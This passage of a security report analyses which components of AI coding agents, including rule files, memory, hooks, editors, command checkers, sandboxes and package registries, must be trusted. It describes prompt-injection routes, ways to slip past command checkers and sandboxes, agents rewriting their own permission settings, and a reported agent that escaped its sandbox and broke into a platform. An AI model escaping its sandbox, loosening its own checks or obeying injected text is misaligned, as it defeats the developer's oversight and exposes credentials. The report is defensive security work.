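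Text can mislead an agent even when nobody intends harm. In a study by Xu and Wu that Dhuri also summarises, Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI changed the project's code to fit the outdated file, and tests failed afterwards in 17 of those. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Someone who maintains a rule file can benefit from such a small change, but an attacker could also use one to misdirect the agent.

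Memory carries this influence from one session to the next. With Claude Code's auto memory, the model writes notes for itself, for instance about the developer's corrections or preferences. According to Anthropic, up to the first 200 lines of the index to these notes load at the start of every conversation. The notes stay until the developer or the model edits or deletes them. If an injected sentence led the model to save a false note, later sessions would begin with that note even after someone removed the sentence from the repository. Each repository has its own notes, which limits how far a false one can spread.

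Like a rule file, a note can do harm only through the model. But Claude Code stores the notes in the developer's home directory, and auto memory is on by default in local sessions. A developer who wants nothing outside the project directory to change has to turn auto memory off, because the agent would otherwise violate that requirement in normal operation.

### Code that runs before the first prompt

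Project settings, hooks and tool server definitions can all make the harness start a program. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes two cases in which code from a repository ran before the developer had typed anything. In Codex, a project file that defined a tool server made the agent start a program from the repository as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, a project setting changed where the agent looked for an ordinary tool it runs at start-up, so it ran the repository's substitute. Neither case required a response from the model or anyone's approval of a command.

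A perfectly robust model would therefore have made no difference. The program starts with the developer's permissions, so these files are in the trusted computing base for the credential and directory clauses however well the model behaves. Only a barrier around the harness itself and everything it starts could remove them from the base.

Developers also use hooks for protection, and Anthropic recommends them for blocking an action regardless of what the model decides. Such a hook is in the trusted computing base because it enforces the policy. A hook in a stranger's repository uses the same mechanism and is also in the base, since it can break the policy.

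Attackers already use this route. Datadog Security Labs recounts a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone a project and mark it as trusted. The editor, Visual Studio Code, then ran a task that the project defined, so the attack did not need a coding agent.

The main defence against such files is workspace trust, a dialog that asks a developer opening an unfamiliar folder whether to trust it. Both of Datadog's cases began after the developer had agreed. The folder becomes trusted once the developer agrees, even if it is not trustworthy. The developer in the example has to answer before knowing much about the code, and declining usually limits what the agent can do.

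Some products add checks for particular kinds of file. Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt in Claude Code for tool servers that a project defines, though some sessions skip it. Codex requires the developer to review each hook and stores a hash of its definition to detect later changes, so a new or altered hook can't run without review. But the hash doesn't cover the script that the hook calls, so someone could replace the script without changing the definition.

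Datadog Security Labs doubts that any checklist can find every such file. Environment settings, for example, mean different things to different programs, so a list of dangerous ones will always be incomplete. It also found that some skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks and may look like plain text, contain commands that run before the model sees the text. It advises treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials.

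### Trust that outlasts the files

*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all attached trust to a project's folder and didn't ask again when the files inside it changed. A developer might inspect every file, trust the folder, and a month later download an update that alters a tool-server definition. Anyone who could get a change into the project could therefore run code on the laptops of people who had trusted an earlier version.

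Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, with code review as the safeguard. OpenAI worried that repeated prompts would teach people to approve without reading. Google said the behaviour was intended.

Mindgard proposes tying approval to the files' contents. When the developer trusts a folder, the harness would store hashes of the configuration files and any scripts they refer to, then compute the hashes again at the start of each session. If a file had changed, the harness would show the difference and wait for a new decision. Mindgard points out that these files rarely change once a project is running, so the prompts should be rare. It also notes that Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project configuration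 but doesn't use it for this purpose.

In August 2025, researchers at Check Point disclosed a similar flaw in the code editor Cursor, which had tied its approval of a tool server to the server's name and not to the command that starts it. Cursor released a fix within thirteen days. Visual Studio Code also requires confirmation when a server's configuration changes.

The vendors have a point that Mindgard underrates. A developer who downloads changes and runs the tests is already executing new code from the same contributors, and no editor or agent asks for fresh approval of every changed test. If the tests run with full permissions, a contributor who is stopped by a check on the configuration files can still attack through the tests. The check is worth much more when the tests run inside a sandbox and the harness runs outside it, because a contributor could then use the configuration files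 to get around the sandbox.

Code review is a weak substitute for a content check. Mindgard notes that a reviewer may not know that a field in a settings file starts a program, and may miss one changed word in a large set of edits. But a content check shows only that something changed, so somebody still has to judge whether each change is safe. It also wouldn't have helped with a repository that was already hostile when the developer cloned it.

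### The editor and its extensions

Editors automatically check files when someone opens them, fetch descriptions of file formats from the web and start helper programs, and they did so long before they included agents. Extensions add more automatic features and normally run with the user's permissions. These features are fairly safe when the user writes the files, but less so once an agent reads strangers' text, because an outsider may then influence what the editor finds in its folders.

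In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed a group of flaws of this kind under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing software.) The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk found more than thirty vulnerabilities over six months, 24 of which received entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Cline. Marzouk was most surprised that the same attack patterns worked on every AI editor tested.

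The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* describes two examples. In one, the agent wrote a file that pointed to a format description on the web. The editor fetched the description automatically, which sent out private data that the agent had put in the address. Showing the developer a preview of the edit didn't prevent the request. In the other, the agent changed a setting that names a helper program, and the editor ran the attacker's code when someone opened a file of the matching type.

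In both cases the agent only edited files, as it is meant to. A checker that looked at the agent's commands would not have refused any of them, and the directory clause permits edits inside the project. The editor then took the harmful step with its own permissions, so a barrier around the agent but not the editor doesn't help here. The same could happen to someone who runs an agent in a terminal while the folder is open in an ordinary editor.

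Marzouk's attacks needed a model that would follow instructions in a stranger's text, so a more robust model would make them rarer, but the recruiters' trick worked without a model. The editor therefore has to be trusted for the credential and directory clauses whatever the agent does, and adding an agent gives outsiders another way to reach the editor. According to Tom's Hardware, Marzouk concluded that nobody can eliminate this class of flaw in the short term because these editors weren't designed with agents in mind.

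### Agents that write their own settings

As described earlier, the agent Amp could edit its own settings file to add commands to the list that ran without approval. An agent with this ability can change what the trusted computing base contains. If a permission rule blocks the only route by which the keys could leave, the credential clause depends on the rule and the code that enforces it, so the model can be left out of the base. But if the model can delete the rule, the clause depends on the model again, even though the enforcing code has not changed. If the model can add a tool server, it can add a new program to the base. These changes may also outlast the session in which the agent made them.

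Nibaldi's 1979 specification required the trusted computing base to control access to its own code and data. Coding agents usually do this by protecting certain paths. Anthropic's list of protected paths for Claude Code includes the agent's own settings, tool-server definitions, editor settings, git's internal files, shell start-up files and the configuration of several package managers. A developer can't approve writes to these paths in advance through an ordinary permission rule. Project settings also can't switch on the mode that skips permission prompts, or auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the developer's place. A stranger's repository therefore can't remove the developer's review in either of those ways.

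The permission mode determines what happens when the agent tries to write to a protected path. Some modes show the developer a prompt, while the mode that skips permission prompts allows the write immediately. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, the request goes to the second model. Anthropic keeps tool output out of the requests that Claude Code sends to that model, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't sway it directly. But the requests do include the project's rule file, so in the running example a stranger's text reaches both the model that tries to change the settings and the model that approves or blocks the change.

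Developers can choose a stricter setting that makes Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse to write to settings files in every mode, with no model involved. But Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the developer's account can. Li and colleagues found this gap when a write that the file tool had refused went through the shell. If there is no sandbox, the repository's tests can also rewrite the agent's settings this way, once the developer approves the command that starts them and before the model receives the results.

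The same weakness affects decisions about who wrote a file. Claude Code waits until the user trusts a workspace before it applies permissions from settings that came with the repository. Anthropic makes an exception for a local settings file that git doesn't track, because it treats the file as the developer's own. That is usually right, but any program running under the developer's account could have created the file.

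Protected paths have deliberate exceptions. Claude Code exempts its memory notes in ordinary sessions, because the model couldn't keep them otherwise. The list of protected paths also leaves out ordinary source code and tests, which the agent must edit to do its job and which will soon run as programs.

### Where each item stands

The table applies the test from the first section, which asks whether a clause could still hold if an adversary fully controlled the item.

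| Item | No credentials leave | Nothing outside the directory changes | No planted flaw in the merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule files | In the base if only a model protects the keys, or if the harness follows imports unchecked | In the base if only a model prevents outside writes | In the base unless a later review would catch the flaw |
| Retrieved documents and issue threads | In the base if only a model protects the keys | In the base if only a model prevents outside writes | In the base unless a later review would catch the flaw |
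| Stored memory | In the base if only a model protects the keys | In the base if only a model prevents outside writes; saving a note may itself break the clause | In the base unless a later review would catch the flaw |
| Project settings, hooks and tool-server definitions | In the base unless a barrier encloses the harness and all it starts | In the base unless a barrier encloses the harness and all it starts | In the base unless a later review on another machine would catch the flaw |
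| Editor, with its tasks and extensions | In the base unless a barrier encloses the editor too | In the base unless a barrier encloses the editor too | In the base unless a later review on another machine would catch the flaw |

On the example laptop, which has readable keys and no sandbox, every item is in the trusted computing base for every clause. If the developer moves the whole job to a disposable machine without credentials, the credential clause no longer depends on any of these items, because the machine has no credentials to leak. The move also protects the developer's other folders.

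Running the agent on a disposable machine does little for the third clause, because the project eventually merges the finished change. The agent has to read the repository and edit the code to fix the test, so a hostile sentence in a comment can still influence the result. Someone has to review the change on another machine, because a hostile editor could display one version and save a different one.

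## Do the command checker and the sandbox have to be trusted?

A disposable machine protects the developer's keys and folders, but many developers run agents on their everyday laptops. There they rely on two lighter controls. The command checker checks a shell command before it runs, and the sandbox limits what the command can reach while it runs.

When the agent runs the cloned project's tests, the checker examines only the command that starts them, but the sandbox also confines the test code. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, so the limits hold even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

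In current products, the command checker is part of the trusted computing base for the credential and directory clauses, because some programs run outside the sandbox and the checker's decision can also let a command out of it. If the sandbox confined everything, the checker could stay outside the trusted computing base for these clauses, because a wrong decision would only start a confined process.

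### What a checker can tell from a command

Checkers mostly work from lists. An allow list names commands that may run without an approval prompt, and a deny list names commands that may not run at all. OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the Codex documentation, describes a checker that compares the first words of a command with the patterns on its lists. One line of shell text can chain several commands, so Codex splits a simple chain into its parts, checks each one and applies the strictest result. If the line uses more complex shell features, Codex checks the whole line as a single command.

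A list of commands is a clumsy way to protect a file, because so many programs can read files. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes this problem in a fluid-flow simulator. Some of its source files held unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler had to read them to build the program, but Roy didn't want the agent, Claude Code, to read them, because it sends whatever it reads to the company that runs its language model.

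Roy listed fifteen routes by which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent, and worked out which ones the permission rules and the sandbox would block. Both would block two, the sandbox alone would block seven, the permission rules alone would block one, and neither would block the other five. In those five, a program that the rules already permit reads the file for the agent: a build recipe, the compiler, the version-control tool, a hook or an MCP server. Roy calls this a failure of complete mediation. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes and inferred the rest from the rules, Anthropic's documentation and the way shells work. The count therefore describes the gaps in one configuration and doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

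Roy's deny list, which protected two paths, grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The last revision, which added no new command names, closed a gap Roy had overlooked. The rules had stopped fifteen commands from reading the protected directory but not the protected file. The rules also interfered with ordinary work. In 54 of 64 refusals over seven weeks, Claude Code refused a whole chain of commands because one of them matched a rule.

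The cloud keys are easier to protect than Roy's files because the tests don't need to read the keys. A sandbox can make the key file unreadable to every shell command, including the compiler and the build. The agent's own file-reading tool, hooks and MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so they can still expose the keys.

A checker can also interpret a command differently from the shell that executes it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that this could happen in all eight coding agents it tested. Any clause that depends on the checker's decision therefore depends on the shell too, so both belong in the trusted computing base.

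### Running exactly what the checker approved

The mismatch arises because agents interpret each command twice. The checker parses the text and, if it approves the command, passes the same text to the shell, which parses it again and might interpret it differently. An agent could avoid this by parsing the command once, checking the parsed form, and executing exactly that form.

Li's proposed repair, ShellPlan, does the equivalent for shell commands:

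1. It translates the command once into a plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments and the files to open. It accepts only part of the shell's language and refers anything else to a person.
2. It checks the plan against the policy. For 20 common programs it has specifications that list the permitted options and arguments. An option that isn't listed fails the check, even if nobody has identified it as dangerous.
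3. It fills in details that only become known at run time, such as the values of variables, and checks the arguments again.
4. It asks the operating system to start the programs in the plan. No part of the original text reaches a shell.

The specifications are necessary because a familiar program may have an option that writes a file or starts another program. An earlier prototype without them allowed 32 of 55 test cases of this kind. ShellPlan also rechecks the destination of a write as it opens the file, in case another program has redirected the path since the first check. Before it runs git, it checks the repository's git settings, which can name other programs for git to start. It never loosens a sandbox that surrounds the command.

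Li proved two theorems about this design. The first is that ShellPlan runs nothing from a command it rejects, and that every program it starts for an accepted command comes from the checked plan or from a small fixed set of read-only checks. The second establishes limits on which programs can run and which files can change. It assumes that every program in the plan has a specification and complies with it, and that the installed programs, the inherited environment variables and the settings outside the project are trustworthy.

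In Li's six test suites, ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack commands. Li then gave ten models a mix of attack and benign tasks, with and without ShellPlan.

| Result | No checker | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 62 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Benign tasks completed, all ten models | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Benign tasks completed, six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
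| Benign tasks completed, four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

ShellPlan added a negligible delay of about 1.3 milliseconds per task, but it left some work unfinished. Most of the unfinished work was among the smaller models, which were worse at finding another way to do something after a refusal. The test was hard on ShellPlan because nobody was available to approve the commands it referred to a person, and 40 of the 100 benign tasks were deliberately written to include shell features it doesn't support. On the standard development tasks, the six frontier models completed all 36 with ShellPlan, as they did without it.

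ShellPlan did less well on commands from real work. When Li replayed 60 recorded agent sessions, it admitted 343 of the 564 steps that only read files. It admitted none from twelve of the sessions, because every command in them began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. A developer would have to approve those steps or do without them.

The stated limits are more serious for the developer with the failing test. Li excluded reads of files outside the project from ShellPlan's scope, so an approved command might still read the cloud keys. The second theorem doesn't cover programs that run the project's own code, such as a test runner. Under a policy that allowed a test runner, 44 of 398 admitted steps had effects that the read-only policy was meant to prevent, and all 44 were test runs. ShellPlan can ensure that the approved test command is the one that runs, but the stranger's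 code can then do whatever the sandbox permits.

Li's audits also show how hard it is to write even a small checker correctly. Reviews of two earlier versions found eight security faults and then six more. None of 21 new attacks on the final version succeeded under the main policies, but Li found an unusual arrangement of repository files that ShellPlan fails to recognise as protected. ShellPlan removes the shell's interpretation of commands from the trusted computing base but adds its own translator and specifications.

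### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Both rely on the operating system's kernel to block forbidden file access and network connections. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any folders the developer has added. They can reach the network only through a proxy, which checks each requested host name against a list of allowed hosts. The list starts empty.

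The sandbox also blocks writes to Claude Code's settings and to several other files that could start programs, even inside the project. Without a sandbox, the stranger's tests could rewrite the agent's settings.

As of late 2026, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools run outside it and follow permission rules instead. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside it, with the developer's full access. All of these components are therefore in the trusted computing base for the credential and directory clauses, however well the sandbox works.

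MCP servers deserve more caution than the word "tool" suggests. A local server is an ordinary program. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that the harness usually starts it once and keeps it running for the whole session. One process therefore receives the input of every call to that server. A publisher's signature shows where the program came from but not what it does, and the signature is just as valid if the program contains a hidden routine or a compromised dependency. A server that the developer installs to look up documentation can read the cloud keys without any instruction from the model.

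Several defaults determine whether the sandbox protects anything:

| Claude Code's default | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|
| The sandbox is off | `sandbox.enabled` turns it on |
| If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it | `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead |
| If a command fails in the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside | `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false, prevents this |
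| Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including credential files | `sandbox.credentials` blocks or masks the credentials that the developer lists |
| A command that needs a new host waits for a decision | `strictAllowlist` refuses any host that isn't on the list |

A developer can also name commands that always run outside the sandbox. So can a repository's settings file, unless stricter settings prevent it.

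The default on reading matters most for the credential clause. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because without network limits an agent could send out the keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. But the network limits apply only to connections that the sandboxed command makes. If a test reads the keys and prints them in an error message, the harness sends that message to the model with the rest of the test output. Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model. A developer who wants to meet the clause strictly has to stop commands from reading the keys.

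By default, the proxy that filters network traffic relies on the host name that the command supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list. Unlike a filter on a separate device, the proxy runs on the laptop, outside the sandbox, so an adversary who controlled it could change files as well as leak keys.

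### Codex, and what an allow list permits

Codex has stricter defaults than Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs local commands in an operating system sandbox that blocks network access and limits writes to the project and temporary directories. If the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits, Codex refuses to run the command, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. A missing component can therefore stop work in Codex, whereas Claude Code in its default configuration runs commands without the sandbox.

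The two sandboxes have similar gaps. Codex's sandbox restricts local commands, while separate controls apply to MCP servers and to commands approved to run outside the sandbox.

Allow lists can widen those gaps. In Codex, a command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Claude Code, an allow rule also lets a command that failed inside the sandbox be retried outside it, unless the developer has turned off such retries. A developer who allows the test command just to avoid repeated prompts may give the stranger's tests full access to the laptop. The checker then decides whether the sandbox applies, so it is part of the trusted computing base for both the credential clause and the directory clause.

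The developer can easily avoid this. Codex runs sandboxed commands in the project without asking, so a test command that works inside the sandbox doesn't need an allow rule. In Claude Code, the developer can turn off attempts to run commands outside the sandbox and leave the test command off the list of commands excluded from sandboxing.

Many agents have no built-in sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses and found none in five of them. Developers may also leave a sandbox unused. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents, recruited through professional and university contacts, and fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. Prasakis regards the figure as anecdotal. OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own staff and doesn't permit open-ended network access, according to *Running Codex safely*.

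### Moving the boundary outward

File tools, hooks and MCP servers are in the trusted computing base because they run outside the per-command sandbox. The developer can confine them by sandboxing the whole harness or a complete working environment. Each choice changes what the credential and directory clauses depend on.

| Boundary | What it confines | What the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
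| Sandbox around each command | Shell commands and the programs they start | The kernel, the sandbox software and its settings, the network proxy, the harness and its file tools, hooks, MCP servers |
| Sandbox around the whole harness | The harness, its tools, hooks, local MCP servers and commands | The kernel, the sandbox software and its settings, the network proxy |
| Container | Everything that runs in the container | The host's kernel, the container software, the choice of shared folders, the network rules |
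| Virtual machine | Everything that runs in the virtual machine, including its own kernel | The virtual machine monitor and the host beneath it, the choice of shared folders, the network rules |

An editor that opens the project outside the boundary remains in the base in every row.

To sandbox the whole harness, Anthropic offers a separate runtime, which is still a research preview. By default it blocks the network and most writes, so the developer has to grant access to the project and to Claude Code's own files in the home directory. With that access, a hostile session could save a hook or a tool-server definition that runs unconfined the next time Claude Code starts outside the sandbox, unless the developer blocks writes to the paths where these are stored. The harness also routinely writes outside the project, so the directory clause needs an exception for those files.

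A container gives a group of programs a separate view of files and network connections, but the programs still use the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a flaw in that kernel can therefore break the isolation of every container on the machine. Some systems reduce this exposure by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel, though this slows the programs somewhat.

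A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hostile program that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to reach the laptop it must also defeat the monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine. Cloud companies use small virtual machines to run code from strangers. Prasakis considers them stronger than containers. They are harder to compare with Seatbelt, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also enforces a detailed policy there. Which is stronger depends on the attacks the developer expects.

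An agent may itself look for a way out of its sandbox. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent system that found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sandbox was part of the trusted computing base whether or not its designers had expected an agent to try to escape.

A stronger boundary also doesn't protect secrets inside it. The container in Roy's study blocked none of the fifteen routes, because the protected files were in the project folder that the container shared. OpenAI warns that if a developer turns off Codex's sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including the credentials Codex uses. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories, which excludes the one the developer has just cloned.

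One solution is to keep the real credentials outside the sandbox and give the agent a placeholder. In *Tracekit Box*, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real value, but only in requests to specified hosts, and removes the value from any reply. Claude Code can mask credentials similarly on Linux, but on macOS it blocks access to masked credential files altogether. Anthropic's cloud version keeps git credentials outside the sandbox, and a proxy checks which branch the agent is pushing to before attaching the real credential. These proxies let confined code use a credential without being able to reveal it. The trusted computing base for the credential clause then includes the proxy and each host that receives the real value.

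### Which clauses depend on which layer

None of these layers can detect a planted flaw in an edit that the agent is allowed to make, but confinement can help indirectly with the third clause by keeping the developer's code-hosting credentials away from the stranger's code. With those credentials, that code might be able to merge a change without the review that is supposed to catch the flaw.

The table shows when an adversary who controlled each layer could break a clause.

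| Layer | No credentials leave | Nothing outside the directory changes | No planted flaw in the merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command checker | In the base if no sandbox protects the keys, or if the checker can let a command out of it | In the base if no sandbox limits writes, or if the checker can let a command out of it | In the base unless a later review on another machine would catch the flaw |
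| Shell | In the base whenever the clause depends on the checker's decision | In the base whenever the clause depends on the checker's decision | In the base unless a later review on another machine would catch the flaw |
| Per-command sandbox, with the kernel and network proxy | In the base if the laptop holds the keys | In the base | In the base unless a later review on another machine would catch the flaw |
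| File tools, hooks and local MCP servers | In the base unless an outer boundary encloses them and the keys are outside it | In the base unless an outer boundary encloses them | In the base unless a later review on another machine would catch the flaw |
| Container or virtual machine around the whole job | In the base if the host holds the keys | In the base | In the base unless a later review on another machine would catch the flaw |

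## Does the package registry have to be trusted?

Suppose the developer runs the whole job in a sandbox with no network access, and the test fails because the project needs a package that isn't on the laptop. Someone then has to open a route to a package registry, usually npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Many companies use a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that other machines don't have to contact the public registries.

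The registry matters to the policy in three ways. It supplies code that runs on the laptop during installation, which a sandbox can confine. It also supplies code that becomes part of the product, and a sandbox does nothing about flaws in that code. Finally, the sandbox lets programs contact the registry, and an open route to a package service can defeat the sandbox itself.

### Code that runs during installation

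Both npm and pip, Python's usual installer, let a package run its own code during installation, with the permissions of whoever started it. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, write that no mainstream package manager treats this step as security-sensitive. A developer who types the command has a moment to notice an odd name, but an agent works faster and often installs packages without asking the developer. A package also brings in others, and Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

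On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises the project's postmortem, reports that they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. The attackers had got their code into the automated process that builds and publishes TanStack's releases, so they didn't need to steal its npm tokens. During installation, the malware collected cloud credentials and other keys from developers' machines and build servers, then tried to infect any other packages the victim maintained. Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes, but TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests.

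The registry worked as intended. It accepted releases from a process that TanStack had authorised and delivered them to anyone who requested them. The result, according to GitLab's advisory database, was malware published "under a trusted identity".

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware affected two employees' devices and the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence that customer data or its published software was affected. But the repositories held the certificates that identify its apps as genuine, so OpenAI replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their apps. In August, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* described another, related worm, whose makers had taken over GitHub accounts tied to popular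 libraries.

If the developer in the example had installed one of the TanStack versions inside a sandbox that hides the cloud keys and allows writes only within the project, the malware could not have read the keys or changed anything outside the project. The registry would then be outside the trusted computing base for the credential and directory clauses, because the sandbox would confine the code even if an adversary controlled npm.

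This depends on the installation happening inside the sandbox. An install command is one of the most likely to fail there, because it needs the network. If the developer then agrees to retry it outside the sandbox, the package and its dependencies get full access to the laptop.

It is also not enough to leave the keys readable and allow connections only to the registry. Public registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so data can be sent out through the permitted address. Disabling installation scripts helps only until someone uses the package. The Russian news report *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) described a worm on npm and PyPI that waited for someone to run the code normally. In the example, the agent would do so moments later, when it reruns the tests.

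### Code that ships in the product

A sandbox can't enforce the clause on planted flaws for packages, just as it can't for the agent's own edits, because once a colleague merges the agent's change, other developers, the build server and eventually the product's users run the package too.

A sensible reading of the clause covers a package's code as well as the project's own files, because a flaw in either can do the same harm. A narrow reading might exclude the package, since the change contains only its name and version, and the code arrives from the registry later.

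Review on another machine can catch the effects of a hostile rule file or editor, but it is weaker for dependencies because the reviewer sees only a new line or two in a list and none of the code behind them. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that issues security guidance, warns that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss changes to dependencies and lock files, which record the package versions a project uses. Unless somebody reads the package itself, the clause depends on the package's maintainers, the maintainers of whatever it requires, the registry that delivers it, and whoever chose it.

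In the example, the model picks the package, but it bases its choice on files that the stranger wrote. Bagmar and Saraf tested how agents handle such files. They built Python projects with working code and misleading setup material that pointed to a wrong package, an untrusted registry or a version with known vulnerabilities. They then asked agents to install the dependencies, without mentioning security, in twelve scenarios and with nine combinations of model and harness.

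Agents corrected obvious misspellings almost every time. They did less well with plausible variants, such as a name missing the real package's hyphen. Nearly all the agents installed from untrusted registries. One agent installed a misspelled package and, when someone later asked whether it had verified the package, listed the checks it had skipped.

The harness affected detection as much as the model did. With the same model, switching harnesses cut detection of one untrusted registry from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30. For a second untrusted registry, the harness that had done worse on the first led to detection in 10 of 10 runs, and the other in none of 10. Most of the comparisons rest on ten runs each, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. A developer can't assume that a model that detected a bad source in one product will detect it in another.

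Bagmar and Saraf closed most of the gap with an ordinary program that checks names, sources and versions before any package code runs. If the project relies on that program, the program and its list of acceptable sources become part of the trusted computing base.

### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, so an attacker can register an invented name and wait for an agent to install the package. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that, on average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models were to invented packages.

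In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the measurement on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered the same roughly 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript, for a total of 199,840 responses. Churilov extracted the package names from install commands and import statements, then checked the doubtful ones against the live registries in November 2026, using two methods on two days. A name counted as invented only if no package with that name had existed when the model wrote it.

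| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Package mentions that were invented, by model | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Responses with at least one invented package, by model | 2.2% to 3.4% |
| Names that all five models invented | 104 |
| Invented names that someone registered within about six months | 25 of 2,282 |

The rates are close to those of the better commercial models in 2024. The gap between open and closed models has disappeared, at least among these five, since DeepSeek's rate was within the range of the others. Someone who registered one of the 104 shared names could reach users of several companies' models, although registry rules make some of those names unavailable to outsiders.

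Invented package names do no harm until someone registers them, and only about 1% were registered. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of these, but at least one carried malware. Churilov also found that models still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

These figures are for single answers. An agent can look up a name before installing it, so its rate might be lower. But the questions had been public since January 2025, and if the models trained on them, the rates would be higher on unfamiliar questions.

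Attackers also don't have to wait for the agent to make a mistake on its own. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) argues that hostile instructions in an agent's skills can steer which packages it picks. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) tested harmless-looking instructions of this kind in Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands. With one variant, the agents ran an installation in 28% to 43% of cases. So for the clause on planted flaws, the text the model reads can matter as much as the registry's security.

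### What hashes and signatures establish

A lock file usually records each package's version and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the package changes. The package manager rejects a download whose hash doesn't match the recorded one.

If the lock file comes from someone trustworthy, its hashes take the registry out of the trusted computing base for the packages it lists. Whoever controls the registry can then withhold a package but can't replace it, as with the storage in Lampson and colleagues' example of a signed message. The packages' maintainers stay in the base, because a malicious package they publish also has a valid hash. In this report's example, the stranger also wrote the lock file, so its hashes can't be relied on. When the agent adds a new package, the package manager records the hash of whatever the registry sent, so the registry has to be trusted for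 that download.

Signed provenance gives more information about a package's origin, in a statement signed during the build that identifies the source repository and build process. This helps against impostors, since someone who publishes under a similar name can't obtain a statement that identifies the real project's repository. It doesn't help with an invented name, because whoever registers the name can build the package from their own repository and obtain a truthful statement of its origin.

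The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance statements. SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for these statements, explains that they correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. The attackers' code was running inside that process, so the packages would have passed a check that they came from the expected place.

SLSA grades build services by level. npm's provenance reaches Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated statements. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep signing secrets out of their reach. According to SLSA, a service that met Level 3 would have blocked the route used against TanStack. Level 3 would be an improvement, but the developer would still have to trust the build service and the source code. Authentication establishes "origin rather than safety or correctness" (Christodorescu et al.,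 2026), so if a maintainer deliberately adds a flaw, a Level 3 service will still build the code and sign an accurate statement.

Independent rebuilding can catch some of what a signature misses. Another party builds the package from the same source on separate machines. If the package's builds are reproducible, a difference between the two copies reveals tampering during the build. Comparing the copies can't detect a flaw in the source, because both would contain it.

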